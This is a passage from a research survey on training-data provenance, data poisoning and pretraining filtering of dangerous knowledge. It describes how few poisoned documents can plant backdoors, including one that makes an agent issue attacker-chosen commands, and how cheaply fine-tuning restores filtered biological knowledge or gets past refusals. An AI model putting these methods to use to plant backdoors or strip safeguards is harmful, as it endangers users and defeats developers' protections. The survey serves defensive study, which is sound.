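The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose looks for the overall character of a dataset. A company that steals medical conversations wants its model to talk like the doctors in them, so it can't remove every trace without losing what it stole the data for. Their test has three parts:

1. The auditor gets the model to generate its own prompts and answers, because prompts from outside could bias the sample.
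2. The auditor compares this sample with the owner's dataset, using a measure that requires similarity in both meaning and choice of words.
3. A statistical test decides whether the similarity is too great for a model that never used the data.

The auditor needs only the model's output, not its weights or token probabilities.

As part of their evidence, Huang and colleagues list the eight most distinctive words in each body of text. The private dataset's list includes "Chat", "query", "Doctor" and "ChatDoctor". The model trained on paraphrased conversations shares six of the words, the distilled model shares seven, and the ChatGPT data shares only two. They report that the full test beat existing methods on medical and legal data and withstood both paraphrasing and distillation.

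This test is hard to apply when an innocent company has very similar data. Two online clinics might use the same greetings and software, which would make their conversations much harder to tell apart than real conversations are from ChatGPT's. A fingerprint also identifies a dataset's style, so the pharmacist couldn't use it to check whether one page was in the training data. The same techniques could also help an attacker extract information about the private data.

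### Provenance tags inside the model

Instead of looking for traces afterwards, a developer can train a model to label its own output. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, gave each training dataset a tag. The model saw each example in two forms, one normal and one that began with a special debug token and ended with the dataset's tag. The training objective was

L = L_standard + β L_debug

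where β controls how much weight the tagging gets. When a developer later adds the debug token to a prompt, the model answers and then names the dataset that the answer supposedly came from.

The test used two models with 8 billion parameters and five datasets, four for instruction tuning and one for reinforcement learning. The models named the right dataset 95.9% and 95.7% of the time on average. A separate classifier that read the finished answers did slightly better, at 98.0% and 98.6%, with only 1 billion parameters. The datasets were also easy to tell apart, because they covered subjects as different as fictional authors, medical questions and hazardous knowledge.

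The built-in tags outperformed external methods on harder tests. When the model could answer only with a multiple-choice letter, external methods had almost no text to analyze, and some fell to near 0% on one dataset. When an answer needed facts from two sources, the tagged models identified both in 99.6% and 99.8% of cases, compared with 95.8% and 94.5% for the classifier. The two-source scoring was generous because each method got ten attempts per question and succeeded if both correct tags appeared anywhere among them, with no stated penalty for extra wrong tags.

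A correct tag may not show what caused an answer. A model that has learned to recognise medical questions can name the medical dataset even if it learned the fact itself in pretraining. The best evidence against simple pattern-matching is that both models stayed at 100% on reworded questions about the fictional authors, but they might have done this just by recognising the authors' names.

The tags could still be useful to a developer, because adding a dataset's tag to the prompt made the models refuse nearly every question related to that dataset and almost no others. They are much weaker evidence for an outsider, because the developer has to add them during training and, as Mo and colleagues acknowledge, somebody could train a model to give false tags. Nobody knows whether the method would scale to millions of overlapping sources.

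### Finding a model's teacher

A student model can inherit problems from the teacher model that wrote its training examples, even if those examples are fully documented. These problems can include traits with no visible connection to the examples. An outsider might therefore want to check which teacher model a developer used.

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the teacher from a list of candidates, using the student's output. They tested summarisation, question answering and instruction-following. Shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence, probably because two models summarising the same article will use many of the same words anyway. Patterns in the parts of speech were more informative, because students tended to use the same patterns as their teachers. For example, "a small dose" and "the nearest exit" share no words, but both follow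 the pattern determiner, adjective, noun.

More access makes it possible to trace individual sentences. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) took answers from distilled reasoning models and measured how likely each sentence was under three models: the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student. It used the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each sentence, so that long sentences wouldn't score lower just because of their length.

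If the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.6 and the original student gives it 0.2, the method attributes the sentence to the teacher, provided the gap is above a chosen threshold. If the original student's probability is much higher, the method attributes the sentence to the student. If all three models give similar probabilities, the sentence counts as shared. Liu and colleagues call the remaining sentences "boosted". For these, the teacher and original student roughly agree but the distilled model differs, usually because distillation made the sentence more likely. On two sets of mathematics and science questions, teacher and boosted sentences made up more than 70% of the output on average.

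This method was designed to study what distillation teaches, not to find an unknown teacher. An auditor would need token probabilities from all three models, including the original student, and a secretive developer is unlikely to provide them. Both methods also need the real teacher to be among the candidates. If it isn't, a related model might look like the best match.

### Proving that data was absent

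Showing that a model used some data is easier than showing that it didn't. To prove that the pharmacist's page was in a committed dataset, a developer only has to reveal the page's hash and the other hashes that connect it to the root of the Merkle tree, about 20 for a dataset of a million records.

A developer can also prove that an exact page was absent if it sorts the records by hash before building the tree. It reveals two neighbouring records and shows that the page's hash would fall between them. But this doesn't rule out edited copies or paraphrases, which have different hashes, so a developer could prove that one version of a dangerous paper was absent while training on another.

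Tests on the finished model don't solve this problem, because a negative result can mean either that the model wasn't trained on the data or that the test missed it, as membership inference did with the paraphrased medical conversations. Asking the model about the subject is also inconclusive, because it might have learned the same facts from other data or might not output facts it has learned.

A developer that filters its data for safety is claiming that something is absent, as in "we removed the papers that explain how to culture this pathogen". Checking this requires searching the whole training set for the subject in any wording, and then confirming that the model was trained on nothing else. Anyone can search the data that the Olmo team published, but they still have to trust the team that no other data was used, because nobody has a practical way to prove what went into a pretraining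 run of that size.

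## Poisoned training data and the limits of dilution

A developer who can't show that a training set is free of dangerous text also can't show that nobody planted any. An attacker who poisons training data in this way often wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Ordinary safety tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them. Poisoning can also work without a trigger, for example when somebody plants text to make chatbots recommend one company's products to everyone.

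Poisoned data differs from bad data in intent. The claim that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix is bad data if a pharmacist mistyped a word on her web page, and poison if somebody posted it so that chatbots would repeat it. A filter that reads only the text can't tell the two apart because the text is identical.

Bad data does less harm when there is more good data around it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small language models on text with varying shares of corrupted tokens. They measured how much worse each model predicted clean text than an otherwise identical model trained without the corruption. The results roughly fitted

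Δ ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, and C and a are fitted constants. If a were 1, halving the corrupted share would halve the damage. A simple theory predicts that a is 2, because a well-trained model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley, where a small shift hardly raises the loss. The measured exponent wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because some of what a model learns depends on rare examples, which would make dilution less effective than the simple theory predicts. Even so, the damage to general quality shrinks as the corrupted share does.

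### Why scale seemed to protect large models

Many people expected targeted poisoning to follow the same pattern, with larger models being harder to poison. They reasoned that an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data, which becomes an impractical amount of text as datasets grow.

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker would poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The poisoned documents in that paper's experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, 0.1% of the data for a model with 600 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, is about 7,000 documents. For Olmo 3 it is 3.3 million documents, and for Beam 14 million. If an attacker needed 0.1%, the argument for dilution would be fairly convincing.

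### Testing the fixed-share assumption

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, and ran every combination three times.

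The backdoor was supposed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. To test it, the team had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had clearly degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

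The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. The backdoor also appeared after the models had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

A plausible explanation is that the trigger rarely appears in clean text, so clean text contains little that contradicts what the model has learned about it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution.

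Clean text seems to help more when it comes after the poison. The team took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and gave it a different backdoor, which switched its output from English to German. Once the attack worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at different speeds in different runs. They didn't repeat this with the gibberish backdoor.

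#### How far the result extends

Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than writing subtly insecure code. Anthropic, which took part in the research, notes that earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training. The team also tested a more harmful behaviour by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But an attacker would need to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which is usually much harder than publishing them on the public web.

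The experiment didn't include a frontier-size model. Beam was pretrained on about 90 times as many tokens as the largest model tested, so applying the figure of 250 documents to Beam would be a big extrapolation. The figure also applies only to this backdoor and these documents. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, but it doesn't establish 250 as a universal threshold.

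The pretrained models also never went through the post-training that would turn them into assistants.

### Does poison survive post-training?

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied text that strangers post in public discussions on other people's web pages. They simulated its passage through the cleaning steps used for Olmo 3, without posting anything on real sites. Of the pages that got through text extraction, 5.5% of those with the added text survived the filters, compared with 7.2% of those with their natural comments, so the filters barely distinguished between the two.

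By one estimate, such poison could reach 0.13% of Common Crawl documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of Olmo's data. The estimate assumes an attacker tries every page, so it's better evidence of a gap in the filters than of a likely attack.

The team trained models of five sizes on data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without using a trigger. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company. The table shows the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens.

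| Parameters | Base model | After instruction tuning | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Base models of every size picked up the bias, but instruction tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. This is encouraging, although the test used only 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of one or two points means little. With less poison, the effect was smaller, but the largest model kept a somewhat bigger share of it, about 20%.

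Graf and colleagues fixed the share of poison, so their larger models also trained on more of it. Their figures still allow a rough check of whether the share or the amount matters more. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a 0.01% poison rate, and the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 at 0.001%. The shares differ by a factor of ten, but the shifts in the base models were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points. This is only suggestive because the models also differ in size, but it fits the finding that the absolute amount matters more.

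#### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean post-training data to turn them into agents that write terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that would let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

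In the most successful version, the trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The average for a single attempt was 50.9%. The 32-attempt figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest, so this backdoor got stronger with model size. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

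It isn't clear why post-training removed more of the company bias from larger models but left the agent backdoor strongest in the largest. Instruction tuning may change the bias directly because the bias affects ordinary answers, whereas the backdoor depends on a trigger that clean post-training never includes. The two experiments also used different models and post-training, so the cause is hard to isolate.

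The agent backdoor needed far more than 250 documents. With 250, the success rate was zero for every combination of model size and trigger that Hu and colleagues tried. These documents were about 200 tokens each, shorter than those in the gibberish experiment. But even 2,500 of them, with slightly more text in total than that experiment's 250, gave a success rate of at most 1.4%.

It is still unknown whether a constant number of poisoned documents would be enough for this behaviour. With the rare trigger, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.8% at 4 billion. The drop may be due to dilution, because the larger model was also trained on more clean text, or to variation between runs. Each figure comes from a single run, and in the main experiment, repeated runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same trigger ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

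### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Diluting poisoned data with clean data can even strengthen the poison's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on data meant to make it talk like someone from the 19th century whenever the user was called Michael. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, it did so in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the team added 20,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, the rate rose to 71.9%, while answers to other users rarely changed. The model that scored the answers was lenient, so the percentages may be too high.

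The probable reason is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the model can't tell which of them the odd behaviour goes with. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, show that it isn't the task. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively; c is much larger because the trigger is a small part of the prompt. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding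 unrelated data (q = 0) has no effect.

The same thing happened with a harmful trait. Under a particular system prompt, 6.7% of a model's answers were misaligned after training on the poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% after training on a mixture. The figure was 4.3% for a model with neither kind of training.

Most of these experiments involved fine-tuning small language models, and other studies have found that clean data weakens poison or makes no difference, so the result doesn't show that clean data is generally dangerous. But if a developer tests a supplier's dataset by training a model on it separately, the dataset might look harmless until the developer mixes it with similar data.

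### What this asks of provenance

If a small absolute number of documents can poison a model, a developer can't rely on the dataset's size for protection. Provenance records can help by showing who could write each piece of text, but the usual ones aren't detailed enough. The record for the pharmacist's page lists her as the creator, but if the page has comments, strangers wrote part of the text. Graf and colleagues suggest handling user comments separately from the main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

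Preferring trusted sources to the point of excluding everything that strangers can edit would remove a lot of useful text. Three quarters of Olmo's pretraining text came from the web, and its quality filter used explanations from a public forum as examples of good writing. The exclusion would also miss poison on a trusted site that an attacker has compromised.

A cheaper defense is to keep a fixed snapshot of the exact text and its content hash, so that nobody can change a page between inspection and training without detection. Comparing snapshots from different dates can also reveal text that somebody added later, which Graf and colleagues propose treating as higher risk. The comparison has to happen before deduplication, which may discard one of the versions. A snapshot doesn't protect against poison that was there from the start, but it does preserve the evidence. Anthropic calls poisoning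 "somewhat defense-favored" partly because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the trained model.

Finding poisoned documents is still very difficult. Among the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo's final mix, 250 poisoned ones would be about one in 12.6 million. A filter that caught 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would still miss 250, so Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall. They also found that effective poison can look like ordinary prose, with no strange strings or formatting for a filter to detect.

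Testing the trained model catches some of what filters miss. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit of 108 poisoned instruction-tuned models. When the auditor knew which task to examine, the audit detected 61 to 64 of them, depending on the run. It did better on the 53 models where the attack worked well, detecting 45 to 49. When the audit also had to identify the task, it named the right one for 53 to 56 of the 108 models, but for only 11 or 12 of the 36 with the least poison.

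For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check commands before they run, for example by restricting what the agent can do or asking a person to approve risky actions. Such checks work even if nobody knows the trigger or finds the poisoned documents, but only against harmful actions that somebody can block.

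## Filtering out dangerous knowledge

A developer can try to remove documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. These documents usually have to use the subject's vocabulary, so they are easier to find than poisoned documents, which can look like any other text.

Developers add most safeguards after pretraining. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for dangerous information it has learned, such as how to culture a pathogen. Unlearning tries to erase that knowledge, for example by training the model until its internal activity on the subject turns into noise. Much of the knowledge often survives both methods. A cleverly worded prompt can get past a refusal, and anyone with the weights can recover seemingly erased knowledge with a little more training. According to *Deep Ignorance*, attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards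 of this kind within several hundred training steps.

A model that never learned a dangerous subject has much less knowledge of it to recover. For example, EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind *Deep Ignorance*, says that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber, even if it never refuses a request.

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives further training by someone who has the model's weights. It matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall released copies or monitor what people do with them.

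### The Deep Ignorance experiment

EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. The models differed mainly in how their training data was filtered. The filtering targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless enough to use in a public test.

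The full filter has two stages:

1. A keyword blocklist. The team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched every training document for these terms. In pretraining, 91.58% of documents passed this check and needed no further review.
2. A classifier for the rest. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. These included ordinary biology, so that the classifier could learn to tell it from the proxy material. It then read each document that the blocklist had caught and removed those that scored above a threshold.

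Searching for words takes very little computation, and the classifier had to process only about one document in twelve. It used an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

The "strong" filter is cruder than the "weak" one because it skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The "weak" filter treated pretraining the same way, but in mid-training it used the classifier to clear nearly half of the documents the blocklist had caught, so it removed only 4.96%. If the classifier was right, the blocklist's precision on the mid-training data was about 53%.

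To measure the models' knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public test with four options per question. A model can score 46% without any knowledge of biology by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The team also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which it never showed the model the options together and instead checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

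On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful examples. The filtered models showed no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

These models were small by current standards and had not been trained to act as chatbots. The test covers facts, and knowing facts about pathogens is only part of being able to help someone misuse them.

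### Putting the knowledge back

Filtering did best when the team attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on the proxy subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with post-training safeguards. Circuit breaking failed even without an attacker, because fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly brought back the hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same text did not give them that knowledge.

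The team concedes that 10,000 steps isn't many, since anybody able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 in computing time.

*Deep Ignorance* defends filtering by arguing that the hard part for an attacker would be getting the data. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material might take rarer expertise. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how good an attacker's data would have to be. The $200,000 also paid for writing test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

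Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences, which are easy to get, and scientists use them to predict how proteins behave. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely affected their predictions of other sequences, and the gap grew with model size. When the largest model predicted the effects of mutations, though, most of the drop in performance came from a single viral family, the retroviruses.

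The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, which came from a public database. Even the largest model regained its ability to predict viral sequences after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. This is a practical problem because developers of biological models already rely on such exclusions. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and the training data for ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins.

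*Deep Ignorance* also tested whether misinformation could strengthen filtering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote documents on the proxy subject to make them wrong, and these were mixed into mid-training. The filtered models then learned the real material slightly more slowly, but their test scores often went up. The paper suggests that text which merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

### Information supplied in the prompt

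A filtered model can still use information somebody gives it. The team wrote 1,000 new questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself.

Circuit breaking worked better here, because models treated with it often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. The two methods therefore complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

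The test mostly measures reading comprehension, because the team designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them trivially after reading the passage. The result doesn't show that a filtered model could work out a plan from technical papers on a subject it wasn't trained on. The team also points out that a person who can find the right document could just read it without the model. That is a good argument about a model that only repeats what it reads, but a weaker one about agents that are better at research than the person using them.

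### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document. For example, an article about growing vegetables in water might mention in one sentence that the method reduces the risk of *E. coli* and salmonella. A filter for medical content would have to either discard the gardening information along with that sentence or keep the whole article.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, removes only the tokens related to the unwanted knowledge. The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models, which had up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to show dangerous abilities. The models were supposed to keep their knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

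Labelling billions of tokens by hand would be hopeless, so Rathi and Radford did it in stages:

1. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. Other language models wrote a description of each feature and picked out the medical ones, leaving 600 after a quality check.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, at four or more standard deviations above the average.
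3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only its last word.
4. They trained a much smaller classifier to imitate these labels, because the original model was too expensive to run over the whole training set. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" might refer to medicine or to computer security.

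They then tried two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model still sees the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The loss becomes

L = −Σ mₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t, and mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. With removal, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model can't read it at all. Removal breaks up the surrounding sentence but leaves less for the model to learn from.

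Rathi and Radford compared token filters with document filters at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the two filters worsened a model's predictions of medical text equally, the token filter worsened its predictions of biology text less, because it can remove a medical sentence without discarding the harmless text around it.

#### What the 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model. They measured the filtered model's loss on medical text, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's computation divided by that estimate, so a developer who left the medical text in could have reached the same loss with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

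The slowdown from filtering increased with model size. As models got larger, unfiltered ones kept getting better at medicine, while filtered ones improved more slowly. This is encouraging, although Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few examples that get past a filter.

An attacker can fine-tune directly on medical text, so they wouldn't have to do 7,000 times as much work. In a test of such fine-tuning, the largest model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method, to catch up with the unfiltered model. With document filtering, it needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

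*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) ran a similar comparison and added a new method. The method filters out medical documents, then follows every 50 ordinary training steps with one suppression step, which raises the model's loss on some of the removed documents. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters. The last column shows how much the filtering or suppression hurt performance on biology questions, measured as the increase in loss on the correct answers.

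| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Increase in biology loss |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2,090,000 | 0.59 |

Suppression made the attacker do about 20 times as much work and modestly reduced the model's performance in biology. It initially had a lead over token filtering, but by the end of a longer attack the two did about equally well on medical questions.

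In absolute terms, 100,000 tokens is only about 125 web pages at 800 tokens a page, while the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 300 million tokens. However, the two experiments measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model could. A model can probably achieve much of that by learning the style and vocabulary of such papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models with factual questions, and facts take longer to learn. Its models were also nearly seven times larger. A claim about tamper resistance therefore means little unless it specifies what the attacker has to recover.

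#### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

Filtering can lead a model to give wrong answers confidently. One of the models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A developer would usually prefer a refusal, but it isn't obvious that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data.

Rathi and Radford trained each model in the same way to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones, probably because unfamiliar words are easy to recognise. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The benefit of token removal applies only to the subject as a whole. Filtered models were worse at telling one medical field from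 another, so a developer would have trouble setting different rules for neurology and infectious disease.

### When harmless parts combine

Filtering works less well when a model can assemble harmful output from harmless parts, as the image generators in *No Safe Dose* apparently did. The table covers the models trained on about eight million images each. The test used 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to produce an unsafe picture.

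| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Cleaner data helped, with no measurable loss of image quality. The classifier that labelled the images might have missed some unsafe ones, so the researchers repeated the 0% experiment using only images that four classifiers had all labelled safe. This lowered the rate only to 13.6%.

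On the 1,000 innocent prompts, only about 1% of the output was unsafe, whatever the model had trained on. The 16.6% therefore measures how the model responds to people trying to misuse it, and is a poor guide to ordinary use. It also depends on the classifier, with rates for the cleanest model ranging from about 9% to 19% across the four used.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number, unlike in the backdoor experiments. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into eight million images and 26.2% when mixed into one million. Safe pictures of people probably offset the effect of unsafe ones, whereas clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger.

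Later training on a small set of safe, attractive photographs made every model less safe. Among the models trained on eight million images, the one with the cleanest data had the largest increase in its unsafe rate, which rose by 8.7 percentage points to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that the photographs made the model better at realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones. It remained safer than the models with dirtier data, but by a smaller margin.

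Text models can also combine what they learn, so a filter's effectiveness depends on how much of a dangerous subject a model can work out from the remaining data. Specific experimental findings are hard to deduce from a general textbook, which may be why filtering worked so well in *Deep Ignorance*. A model needs no specialist facts to behave badly, and filtering out toxic text has had much less consistent results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

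### What AI companies say they filter

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such filtering from a leading company. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they chose a much smaller fine-tuned model that did nearly as well.

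Chen and colleagues also tried using the small classifier first and the large one second. Although the large one had scored highest in the earlier test, models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They think the artificial documents in that test were too different from real web pages. A filter's accuracy on a convenient test set may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works in practice.

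The chosen filter cut accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because random guessing scores 25%:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Both descriptions are correct, but a drop of 2.9 points is a much weaker result than the near-random scores in *Deep Ignorance*. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model was already close to guessing, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge or report how much data the filter removed.

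OpenAI has said less about its filtering. According to the documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies have the resources for this kind of work but are "incredibly secretive" about it. She attributes the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

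Some open-weight developers don't claim to filter out weapons-related content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. Its developer, Reflection, argues that it adds no material risk beyond comparable open models, but any developer can argue this as long as the others don't filter either. Shared filters for weapons-related content would help, and Bengio and colleagues list them among their research priorities.

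### Legitimate users of dangerous knowledge

The main objection to filtering is that dual-use knowledge has many legitimate users. Doctors, for example, need to recognise the effects of a nerve agent. General benchmarks are a poor measure of what these users would lose. *Deep Ignorance* found no damage to unrelated abilities, but its strong filter removed one in twelve documents, many of them apparently harmless. In Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, filtering out medical documents barely affected general knowledge but did reduce knowledge of biology.

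A company that keeps its weights private has a fairly good way to give vetted users the knowledge that filtering removes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests offering the filtered model to the public and giving vetted users a copy that has since been trained on the missing material. The company could also let vetted users connect the filtered model to a restricted database, since such models can use information in the prompt. But a company like this has less need of filtering, because it can also monitor conversations and block dangerous requests.

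Nobody can vet the users of a model with open weights. A vaccine laboratory would have to fine-tune the filtered model on its own papers, which could be quite cheap according to the estimates above. An attacker with the same papers could do this too. Filtering an open model is therefore most useful when legitimate users have much better access to data and expertise than attackers do. That is more likely for unpublished or specialised laboratory knowledge than for viral sequences in a public database.

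Ordinary users are harder to provide for, because they may not know they need the information that was filtered out. A broad filter for chemical weapons might well remove a pharmacist's page on the dangers of mixing cleaning products, along with similar pages. Someone who asks the resulting model for a stronger bathroom cleaner won't think to supply a chemistry paper or apply for vetted access. Developers should therefore test a filter on everyday safety questions as well as on university biology.

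## Choosing data to shape a model's behaviour

A filter can keep a model from learning certain facts, but developers also have to consider how the model uses the facts it has. A model that knows bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas could warn someone about to clean a bathroom, or help someone who wants to make the gas. A model's knowledge is what it can state or use, while its disposition is what it tends to do when it could respond in several ways, such as refusing a harmful request or complying.

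*Deep Ignorance* notes that filtering worked well for facts about pathogens, but that other researchers who filtered out toxic and generally harmful text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to talk into bad behaviour. The paper speculates that filtering works for precise facts because they come from a small subset of documents, whereas a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to resist it. The experiments on behaviour only partly fit this explanation.

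### Removing, rewriting and marking harmful text

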